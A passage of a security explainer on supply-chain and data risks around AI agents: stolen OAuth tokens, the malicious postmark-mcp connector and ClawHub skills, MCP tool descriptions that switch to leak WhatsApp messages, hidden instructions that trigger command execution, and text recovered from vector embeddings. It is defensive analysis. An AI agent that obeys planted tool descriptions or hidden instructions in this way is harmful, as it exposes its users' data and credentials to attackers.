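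Drift, a chat agent that records sales leads, needed some access to Salesforce but had little need to read thousands of support cases. Without that permission, attackers could not have used its connection to get the keys pasted into those cases. Access is harder to limit for a general-purpose agent. A user who wants it to handle whatever comes up cannot say in advance which files it will need, and selecting "Allow All" is the quickest option.

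#### Expiry and revocation

Short-lived access tokens help only when the thief has no usable refresh token, and in the Drift case the refresh tokens were exposed as well. A time limit on the grant itself would help more. If the permission lapsed after 90 days unless the user renewed it, access for abandoned experiments would end without anyone having to remember to revoke it. However, agents that run unattended, such as the furniture shop's, would stop working when a grant expired.

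Revoking a stolen token before it expires depends on someone noticing the theft. Everywan lists the five events that make Microsoft's Entra identity service end a session early, including a password change and an administrator's order. An infected computer doesn't trigger this unless it leads Microsoft's software to rate the user as high-risk. A self-serve account outside the company's identity system would not have this protection.

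#### Binding a token to a network or device

Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. Of the 20 suspicious addresses Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses, most of the known malicious connections would have failed. An attacker inside Drift's AWS environment might have sent the requests from there, but that would have been slower and easier for Salesloft to notice.

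The same check would not have protected a mailbox connected to a hijacked Claude account, because the requests to Google do come from Anthropic. That case calls for tying the browser session to one computer, as Device-Bound Session Credentials does, so that a copied cookie is useless on another machine. Okta reports that Chrome has supported this system on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website must also add support, and adoption is at an early stage.

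For tokens that a vendor stores, the equivalent is Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, in which the app has to use a private key to prove that it is the token's rightful user. This works well if the key is in separate hardware or a separate system, because an intruder will take both the key and the tokens if the vendor stores them together.

#### Administrator approval

Requiring an administrator to approve new apps would probably have stopped the Context.ai grant, or at least its "Allow All" permissions. It would not have kept out Drift, which companies wanted and had approved. Trend Micro therefore recommends treating every connected app as a vendor, with an initial review, regular renewals and monitoring for unusual use. Renewals matter most for products like AI Office Suite, which its maker had shut down before Vercel learned of the theft.

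Approval also has to be quick, because an employee who waits three weeks for permission to connect a tool may instead download the files and upload them to a personal account. The company then has no grant to revoke and no record at Google that an outside app read the files.

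## Malicious connectors and skills: postmark-mcp and ClawHub

Users install malicious connectors and skills and supply the credentials themselves, so the publisher doesn't have to break in anywhere, whereas the attackers in the Drift and Context.ai cases had to break into a vendor that held other people's tokens. In September 2025, the publisher of an email connector called postmark-mcp added a line of code that copied users' outgoing mail. A few months later, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, a public marketplace.

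### How a connector or skill reaches an agent

Many MCP servers are ordinary packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. To add one, a developer adds the command that starts the server and any credentials it needs to the agent's configuration file. The host application then runs that command. For a remote server, the developer enters a web address instead of a command and installs nothing.

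A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. The agent loads them in full when the skill's description suggests it would help with the task (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*).

Code from either source usually runs with the permissions of the person who started the agent. Unless that person runs it in a sandbox, it can open their files and contact any server. It can also use the credentials in its configuration. For example, an email connector needs a key that can send email, so malicious code in the connector can use that key to send messages the user didn't authorize.

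Tool descriptions and skill instructions can do harm without any malicious code, because the model processes them much as it does a user's requests. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp connector and to a malicious server. The server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then switched after its second use to a malicious one that led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

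### postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. Koi, a security company, reports that a developer copied the code of Postmark's genuine connector from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. This developer controlled the package from the start, unlike the LiteLLM attackers, who took over a real project's releases.

According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied (BCC) every message to an address at a domain Koi linked to the same developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also traces the change to that version.

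If the furniture shop's agent had used this connector to send its replies, the model would have supplied the recipient, subject and text, and received confirmation that the email had gone out. The connector's code added the extra address after the model made the call, so neither the model nor an employee who approved each call would have seen it. A firewall that let the connector contact only Postmark would probably not have helped, because Postmark would have delivered the copy. The shop could have found the address in its email logs, where Koi told users to look.

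Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. These dates suggest that users had much less time to build trust in the package than Koi's account implies, since Koi describes a betrayal of trust built up over a long period. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A three-day delay on updates would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but it would not have been long enough here.

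#### The estimate of 300 organisations

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were exposed each day, a figure it calls a guess. It started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated the resulting 300 as separate organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

The 300 is an estimate, not a count of identified organisations. Koi gives no evidence for the 20%, and, as with LiteLLM, one organisation may account for many downloads.

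The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads, and Koi's weekly figure covers nearly all of them. Some of those downloads were probably of the clean versions, so the number of affected organisations could be far below 300.

When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations from npm, but installed copies could keep forwarding mail. Affected users had to remove the connector and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

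### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot, that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company. The report dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more.

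Most of these skills relied on deceiving the user. A skill advertised as a tool for summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet came with professional-looking documentation, including a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program. Windows users downloaded a ZIP file whose password kept antivirus software from scanning the contents. Mac users pasted a terminal command that downloaded the malware.

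Koi (2026) identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents, server login keys, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes and could capture API keys.

A few skills contained the malicious code themselves. One posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's configuration file to an outside address. Antiy CERT notes that this file holds credentials for paid AI services such as Claude and OpenAI. Two others offered a working search of the betting site Polymarket, but each search also opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the user's computer. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed the code that opened this connection.

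#### Why the totals differ

| Source and date | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, so 11.9% |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 1,184 | Every package in ClawHub's upload history, including removed ones |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Continued scans as the marketplace passed 10,700 skills, so under 8% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 206 | Latest versions of 67,453 public skills, so 0.3% |

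Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 skills is the largest because it includes skills that ClawHub had already taken down. Antiy CERT traced all of them to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills on its original list to a single campaign. The two companies' lists probably overlap heavily, so adding their totals would count many skills twice.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding of malicious code in about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed during the platform's first weeks. This is a share of Bitdefender's own sample, so it does not conflict with Koi's 11.9%.

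A higher number, 1,467, comes from a scan of 3,984 ClawHub skills. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeats it as a count of malicious payloads, but also reports that 36.82% of the scanned skills, which is 1,467, had at least one security issue. The figure therefore appears to count skills with any security issue, including careless mistakes, and should not be compared with the malware totals.

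Part of the fall from 11.9% to 0.3% is real, because ClawHub removed many malicious skills and the marketplace grew more than twentyfold. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, since Koi's researchers checked their findings by hand, while the May figure comes from an automated review with its own definition of malicious.

Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages from one account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total. None of these figures is a count of victims. Downloading most of the malicious skills did no harm unless someone also followed the instructions, and nobody has published how many people did.

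### What scanners find

OpenClaw's founder responded to the attacks by adding a report button. ClawHub automatically hides a skill once three users have reported it. This system depends on users noticing malicious skills, and three accounts could presumably hide a competitor's legitimate skill. By May, ClawHub was also running each skill through three scanners and an automated review.

Koc and colleagues compared the scanners on all 67,453 skills. Several of these researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners.

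| Scanner | What it examines | Skills it flagged | Share it flagged of the 206 judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files in the skill, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 48.7% | 6.8% |

More than half the skills received at least one flag, but only 468 (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had only one flag, and 91% of those flags came from SkillSpector. SkillSpector warns about broad permissions as well as abuse, so it flags many legitimate skills. For example, it gave the maximum risk score to a skill that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files.

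Comparing VirusTotal with the static analysis is fairer because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Only 586 skills were flagged by both, about one in eight of those static analysis flagged. A marketplace that used only one of the two would miss most of what the other flags.

The study measures agreement between scanners, not accuracy. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, made the final judgement for almost every skill, and no human checked the labels in the released data. The malicious category also covers more than malware, including a browser tool that promotes bypassing CAPTCHAs but may be harmless to the person who installs it.

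#### Flaws in honest connectors

Connectors can also expose data through mistakes. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) examined 222 MCP servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub. Tools that search source code for known weaknesses found at least one in 191 of the servers (86.0%). The most common, at 30.4% of the 15,962 findings, was missing authorization, meaning that the code does not check whether a caller may perform an action.

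These findings are automated warnings, and the study did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws they report. A missing check is serious on a server that strangers can reach, but may not matter on one that a single person runs on a laptop. The sample also leaves out less popular projects and other programming languages.

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Their software looks for flaws in individual tools and for tools that are dangerous in combination. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a file, then ask the first to run the file.

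The software produced 27,123 reports, 31% of them about combinations of tools. The researchers then sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them in an isolated environment. They confirmed 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 about combinations. None of those 19 attacks worked when the researchers ran only the last tool in the combination, so checking that tool alone would have missed the problem.

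The 83% may not hold for the whole collection, because the sample had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and only 13% of its reports concerned combinations. The same tests are also a reason to be cautious about surveys like Kumar's. Semgrep, another tool that searches code for known patterns, made 141 reports on the 100 servers, and the researchers could confirm only 27.

Zha and colleagues assume that the server's operator is honest, so their method looks for flaws that outsiders could exploit. It was not designed to find a connector like postmark-mcp, whose publisher added the harmful line on purpose.

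### Changes after approval

If the furniture shop had reviewed postmark-mcp on 16 September 2025, it would have found nothing wrong, but a day later its approval would have covered a version nobody there had read. Shen and colleagues use the term "audit-runtime gap" for the difference between the files a reviewer approved and the files an agent later loads. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull". It noted in March that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

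Alerts alone might not help much, because honest developers often change their tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of the MCP servers it studied had modified 32.5% of their original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Users warned about every change will probably start approving changes without reading the warnings.

Public registries don't record enough to show which changes matter. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers in the MCP registry. It could compare only descriptions, package names and web addresses, because the registry does not keep versions of the tool definitions. The text that the model reads for every tool on a server could therefore change without the registry showing it.

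*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a registry for 89 days and concluded that rechecking servers on a schedule based on their past changes misses too many rewritten descriptions. This was true even though changes were concentrated in a few servers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that only 8.6% of 19,099 servers ever rewrote their descriptions, and that the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. The study recommends tying each approval to the exact content and also rechecking every server periodically. postmark-mcp shows why a server's history is a weak guide, since its earlier versions gave no sign of the malicious change that followed.

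#### Checking a fingerprint

Shen and colleagues propose blocking any skill whose files have changed since reviewers approved it. On approval, the skill's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, is stored in a registry that nobody can secretly alter. The agent's loader recalculates the hash each time it loads the skill and refuses it if even one character has changed. In their tests, the local check added less than half a millisecond, and contacting the registry took between 52 and 158 milliseconds. The design works only if the agent has no other way to load skills.

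A matching hash proves that the files are the same, not that they are safe. It also covers only the files in the package, so the ClawHub skills that told users to download a helper program would have passed, because the malware was on another website. An attacker could have linked to a harmless program during the review and replaced it with malware afterwards.

Customers can compare a remote connector's tool descriptions but cannot see the code behind them. *ProbeID* (2026) tests behaviour instead, by repeatedly sending a server the same requests and comparing the answers. Over more than two months, seven tools on 16 servers changed their answers while every recorded version number stayed the same. These changes are not proof of malice, since one of the tools reports current conditions and its answers ought to change.

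*ProbeID* also simulated a malicious switch, and checking behaviour reduced the share of corrupted answers that reached the agent from 6.3% to 1.7%. An attacker could try to evade such checks by answering test requests honestly. Postmark-mcp would also have been hard to catch this way, because it still reported each email as sent.

### The dispute over MCP's design

In April 2026 OX Security, which sells security software, argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that a flaw in MCP itself puts users at risk. The argument concerns MCP servers that run locally and communicate over standard input and output. To start one, the host application runs whatever command is in its configuration. Anthropic, which created MCP, built this behaviour into its official software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to add MCP to their own products.

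Suppose the furniture shop has a web page where staff can add connectors, and the page passes whatever they type to the SDK. An intruder who reaches the page can enter a command that copies the shop's API keys. *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental*, a post on the blog getcommit.dev, explains that the SDK runs the command before checking that it started an MCP server. The page would show an error, but only after the keys had been copied.

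OX demonstrated the problem by running commands on six live platforms. It listed ten vulnerable products, including LiteLLM, which already had a fix available. In the code editor Windsurf, instructions hidden in content the agent read could trigger the attack without any action by the user. OX also submitted a test package to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

The estimate of 200,000 is much weaker. OX's announcement cites more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", but doesn't show how OX calculated the last number. A program that uses the SDK is vulnerable only if an attacker can also change the command. An outsider can't do that if the shop's engineers write the configuration file themselves and nobody else can edit it. The 200,000 is therefore best read as OX's upper limit on possible exposure, not a count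 of servers that an attacker could take over.

OX first raised the issue in November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the design. It replied that "this design does represent a secure default", according to getcommit.dev. OX reports that Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking the input they pass to the SDK.

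In Anthropic's view, each developer whose product accepts connector settings from outsiders has to fix that product. OX suggests that the SDK maintainers instead restrict what the SDKs will run, either with a list of allowed commands or by letting them start only programs declared in a manifest. It argues that one such change would protect every product built on the SDKs.

Anthropic has a good point about where the flaw lies, since a local server has to start somehow and OX itself advises developers to treat outside configuration as untrusted. But when ten products make similar mistakes, asking every developer to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. A safer default would catch some of those mistakes.

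The change would probably protect fewer products than OX suggests, because developers would first have to install the new SDK and lists of allowed commands can fail. Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had such a list, and OX got around it through the arguments to npm and npx, tools that can download and run packages. Blocking npx would break the many connectors that start this way, but allowing it without further checks could let an attacker run a malicious package.

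### The NSA's guidance

The NSA published its guidance on 20 May 2026, a month after OX's announcement. The guidance does not cite OX, but it assigns work to both sides of that dispute. It criticises MCP's "flexible and underspecified design" and calls for clearer specifications. It also asks developers to code more carefully because MCP, according to its documentation, cannot enforce its security principles.

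The NSA warns that a server a user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without the user consenting again. Users may never learn of the change, whether it is malicious or a legitimate improvement.

The agency recommends choosing actively maintained projects and applying an organisation's strictest code review to connectors. When private data is involved, it prefers a local server to a remote one. A local server keeps the data away from the connector's operator, but only if its code is not malicious. The malicious postmark-mcp connector was also a package that users installed themselves.

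For that reason the NSA also advises running each tool in a sandbox and sending outgoing connections through a proxy that allows only approved addresses. If OpenClaw users had done this, the proxy could have blocked the fake weather skill from sending their keys to an outside site. Neither measure would have helped a Mac user who pasted the malicious command into a terminal outside the sandbox.

The NSA also recommends that organisations validate the parameters of each tool call, treat every tool's output as untrusted, and log each call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It suggests adding digital signatures and expiry times to MCP messages so that an attacker cannot alter them or resend them later. Signatures would not expose a malicious connector, because it can sign its own messages correctly.

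Finally, the NSA tells organisations to keep an inventory of their MCP servers, with versions and known problems, and to scan their networks for unapproved servers. With an inventory, the furniture shop could have checked within minutes whether it ran version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp. A network scan could easily miss connectors that communicate only over standard input and output, because they don't need to open a network port. To find them, the shop would have to search the configuration files on its employees' computers.

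## Vector databases and the text that embeddings reveal

The furniture shop's agent looks up refund rules and old complaints in a vector database, which searches text by comparing lists of numbers called embeddings. A thief can often recover text from embeddings, though a company may assume otherwise because people can't read the numbers directly. By 2020, researchers could recover 50–70% of a sentence's words from its embedding, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), and later methods sometimes recover short texts word for word.

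### How the search works

Many vector databases store the text of each passage with its embedding, because the agent needs the text for its prompt. A thief who copies such a database can read the text directly. A company can instead keep the text on its own servers and send only the embeddings to a hosted database, which returns the IDs of the matching passages. A thief who copies the hosted database then has to reconstruct the text from the embeddings.

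To find passages close to a question, databases commonly use cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

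Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and a customer's question about getting her money back became (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | (4, 3, 0) | (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Delivery times | (0, 3, 4) | (0 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.48 |
| Caring for leather | (0, 0, 5) | (0 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0 |

The database returns the refund policy. Real embeddings are much longer. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers per embedding, which take up 6,144 bytes at four bytes each. A million embeddings take up about 6.1 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about eight minutes over a 100-megabit connection.

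An embedding can also be larger than the text it represents. An 800-token passage, the default size in OpenAI's hosted stores, is about 3,200 characters of English. An embedding is therefore large enough to hold the words, but how much of the text it preserves depends on the embedding model.

### Recovering text from an embedding

Embedding inversion means finding the text whose embedding is closest to a stolen one. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, write the task as:

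x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen embedding, φ is the embedding model and x is any candidate text. The answer, x̂, is the candidate whose embedding is most similar to e. Nobody can try every possible text, so the Vec2Text method learns to guess the text and then corrects its guesses.

The attacker first embeds about five million passages of ordinary text, which cost about $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices. The attacker then uses the passages and their embeddings to train a model that predicts text from an embedding. Given the stolen embedding, this model produces a rough first guess at the original text. Next, the attacker embeds the guess and gives a second model the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model rewrites the guess, and the attacker repeats the process with the new guess.

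In one example, the hidden sentence described a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but the wrong town and date, and scored 0.85. The second had the right year and profession, and the third lacked only a comma. The fourth was exact and scored 1.00.

The table gives the best results, which took 50 rounds of correction and used several candidate guesses in each round for the first three rows. The overlap score, F1, combines the share of the original's words that appear in the guess with the share of the guess's words that appear in the original.

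| Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly | Word overlap (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an open model | Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | Web passages of about 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | Web passages of about 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |
| GTR-base | Clinical notes cut to 32 tokens | 26.0% | 81 |

Exact recovery is a stricter test than a thief needs. Vec2Text reproduced only a quarter of the clinical notes perfectly, but it recovered 89% of the patients' full names. (The names were fake ones that other researchers had inserted into anonymised records.)

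In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments with the original trained models and got similar results. They also recovered a fraction of the difficult passwords they tried from a 2015 leak. This matters for support tickets because customers sometimes paste credentials into them. But they too found that the method works much worse on longer texts.

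### Attacks that need less knowledge

Vec2Text works only if the attacker knows which embedding model the victim used, can send it text and spends days training an inverter for that model. Later methods drop some of these conditions but are usually less accurate.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSInvert, a method for reconstructing text from embeddings that needs no training for each new embedding model. A language model writes candidate texts one token at a time, and the attacker keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the stolen embedding. The language model then paraphrases the best candidate to improve it, and a separate correction model combines several attempts into one. Reconstructing each 32-token passage took 90 seconds on a single graphics processor. The attacker must still be able to query the victim's embedding model.

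ZSInvert's reconstructions scored between 50 and 60 for word overlap with the original text. That is weak evidence of exact recovery, because two older methods in Morris and colleagues' comparison scored 47 and 51 without recovering a single passage exactly. Zhang and colleagues report that 82–92% of reconstructions of emails from the energy company Enron leaked information. They asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original, so a reconstruction that got only the topic right could count as a leak.

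In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from ZSInvert than Zhang and colleagues had reported. On GTR-base embeddings with a little random noise added, the word overlap was 15, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 54 at the same noise level. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a different mix of texts, but the gap is large enough that ZSInvert's published scores need confirmation.

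*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two related methods. ALGEN trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model, then uses a few leaked embeddings to learn a conversion from the victim's model to the attacker's. Zero2Text needs no leaked examples and learns the conversion as it goes by sending candidate sentences to the victim's model.

The same paper concludes that every attack it surveys needs either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The vec2vec method, which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, needs neither. It is based on the idea that different models arrange meanings in similar patterns. If one model places refunds close to returns and far from leather care, another probably does too. The software learns to translate a collection of embeddings from an unknown model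 into the format of a known one, and the attacker can then run an inversion method on the result.

For the best pair of models, vec2vec followed by inversion revealed information about 80% of the Enron emails tested, but the test used only 50 emails and a language model again judged the results. Translation worked less well on medical records. Between models of different families, the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in only 1–60% of cases.

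Vec2vec also needs many stolen embeddings to learn from. In one test, it found the right match 92% of the time with a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000 and only 1% with 10,000. If the furniture shop had 5,000 passages, the translation would probably fail. Having so few may not protect the shop, though, because most companies use one of a few well-known embedding models and an attacker could try each in turn.

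### Newer models and longer passages

The best evidence on newer commercial models comes from Elaasar and Lopes's *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). They trained Vec2Text inverters for text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, then tested them on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

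| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

An attacker could probably exceed these rates. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one guess at a time. Under those limits, they recovered 9% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, while Morris and colleagues reached 92% on the same model with a longer search and closely matched training text. A more determined attacker might also do much better on OpenAI's model.

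However, the health results may overstate what the embeddings revealed. The texts were short prompts, not patient records, and many had predictable openings, such as a request for the symptoms of a disease. The study did not measure how many of them an attacker could guess without the embedding.

It is much less clear how well inversion works on the passages companies usually store. Vec2Text's published tests stop at 128 tokens, and at about that length its word-overlap scores were between 52 and 65 on kinds of text it had not been trained on. *Rep2Text* (2025) went up to 256 tokens, but it tried to recover text from a language model's internal state rather than a search embedding. As texts grew longer, its reconstructions lost much of the wording but kept most of the topic.

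If the same holds for search embeddings, a thief would learn roughly what an 800-token passage is about but could not reproduce it. Short records are more exposed. If the shop stored each customer message separately, the sentence about the hospital stay would be close in length to the texts that researchers recover best.

### Databases open to the internet

Thieves rarely need to reconstruct text from embeddings when the database is open to anyone. The security company UpGuard surveyed 406 instances of Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. Judging by their internet addresses, most were in the United States and Europe. Most had rudimentary uses, but one held up to 4,000 collections, which is Chroma's term for separate sets of records.

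FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites a higher figure from the security company TrendAI, which found 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet between September and December 2025. The two figures don't conflict, because a server reachable from the internet may still require a password.

Neither count shows how many of the databases held sensitive data. The best example of sensitive data being exposed comes from LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026). LeakIX scans for several products, including Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus, and found documents about uranium mining that anyone could search. It blames organisations that feed documents into AI search systems without considering where the embeddings end up.

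Some of this exposure comes from default settings. Orca Security notes that Weaviate, Milvus, ChromaDB and Qdrant all support authentication, but advises owners to enable it themselves. An engineer who starts one of these databases for an experiment may never enable authentication, and the experiment can gradually become the live system.

Turning on authentication does not always protect a database. Older versions of Milvus also opened port 9091 by default, for monitoring and management. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26190*, the full programming interface was available there without a login, so an outsider who could reach the port could change data and manage credentials even if the owner had set a password on the main port. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed the flaw.

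In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw in ChromaDB that could let an outsider run code on an exposed server without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026). ThaiCERT reports that the package has nearly 14 million downloads a month, but, as with LiteLLM, downloads are a poor measure of how many servers were at risk.

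The password can also leak from another part of the stack. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* reports that AnythingLLM, an open-source program for asking a language model questions about documents, exposed its Qdrant API key through a setup page that required no login. Version 1.10.0 fixed this, and PointGuard AI knew of no confirmed exploitation.

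All three flaws are much less serious if the database is on a private network. The furniture shop rents its database from a specialist vendor, so it has no port to close. It still has to protect its API key and ask the vendor how the service is set up.

### What deletion removes

When a customer asks the shop to erase her data, deleting the original ticket does not delete the passages and embeddings made from it. The shop has to know which passages came from the ticket so it can delete them and their embeddings too. The embeddings may stay on the disk even after the shop deletes them from the database.

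Comparing a question with every embedding would be slow, so many vector databases link each embedding to its nearest neighbours and follow the links towards the best match. Removing one embedding could break paths that lead to others, so the database often marks a deleted record and hides it from results without removing its embedding.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into ChromaDB and deleted 500. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted records, but its folder stayed the same size. The researchers then read the index file directly and recovered all 500 embeddings almost unchanged.

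The researchers' evidence is weaker for two other products. FAISS, a search library, has an index type with no delete function, so they could only treat some of its records as deleted. They could not read Weaviate's files, and inferred that the embeddings were still there because disk use rose from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after deletion. Disk use could also rise if Weaviate removes deleted records later, in a clean-up that had not yet run.

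The researchers also ran Vec2Text on deleted embeddings from 98 Wikipedia biographies and recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places. These embeddings came from GTR-base, for which a trained inverter already exists. The same inverter recovered almost nothing from OpenAI's embeddings, which undercuts the claim in *Ghost Vectors* that attackers don't need to know the victim's embedding model. OpenAI's embeddings still aren't safe, since Elaasar and Lopes succeeded with an inverter trained for an OpenAI model.

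Rebuilding the index from the remaining records removes the deleted embeddings from the live database but not from backups. If the shop keeps monthly backups for a year, the customer's embedding could remain in them for a year after she asked for its removal. Hosted services add their own delays, such as the 30 days OpenAI allows itself to remove a deleted vector store.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose handling a customer's deletion request by encrypting her embeddings and then destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and nobody could recover text from the result. But until a later clean-up removed the encrypted entries, searches returned on average only 90.4% of the ten results they should have.

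The comparison with rebuilding is somewhat unfair. The researchers count rebuilding as a failure because an attacker might have copied the index beforehand, but they acknowledge that a copy made before encryption would be just as readable. To cover old backups too, a company would have to encrypt each customer's embeddings from the start, under a separate key that it never stores in those backups.

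### Noise, compression and encryption

A company could make stolen embeddings harder to invert by changing the numbers before storing them, but this could also make search less accurate because search relies on the same information as inversion.

Adding random noise to embeddings looked promising at first as a way to stop Vec2Text from recovering the original text. When Morris and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in an embedding, search quality fell by about 2%, while Vec2Text's score for matching runs of words dropped to 13% of its former level. Noise ten times stronger made search useless.

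Unlike that inverter, the one Wang and colleagues built was trained on noisy embeddings. Vec2Text struggles with noise partly because it compares two embeddings that each contain some, so the errors add up. Their method first estimates the clean embedding, then recovers the text. On 32-token texts it scored 0.49 out of 1 for matching runs of words, compared with 0.19 for Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings and 0.63 with no noise. Their attacker had to know or estimate the noise level and collect millions of noisy examples, which is realistic against a public embedding service but harder against a company that adds the noise privately.

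Companies often compress embeddings anyway, by storing each number in one byte instead of four. Seputis and colleagues found that this greatly weakened Vec2Text without harming search, whereas Chakraborttii and colleagues found that it preserved 93% of the reconstruction quality. The results may be compatible, because the reconstructions in *Ghost Vectors* were already rough, and compression probably removes the fine detail that exact recovery needs while leaving the gist. An attacker could also train on compressed embeddings, as with noisy ones.

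Another approach is to rotate all the embeddings by a secret amount. Rotation does not change the angles between them, so search works exactly as before. But *SHARD* (2026) argues that this is not a security guarantee if an attacker can work out the rotation from a few examples. An attacker who finds the secret in the server's settings doesn't need examples. Chakraborttii and colleagues reversed a rotation this way and recovered as much text as from unprotected embeddings.

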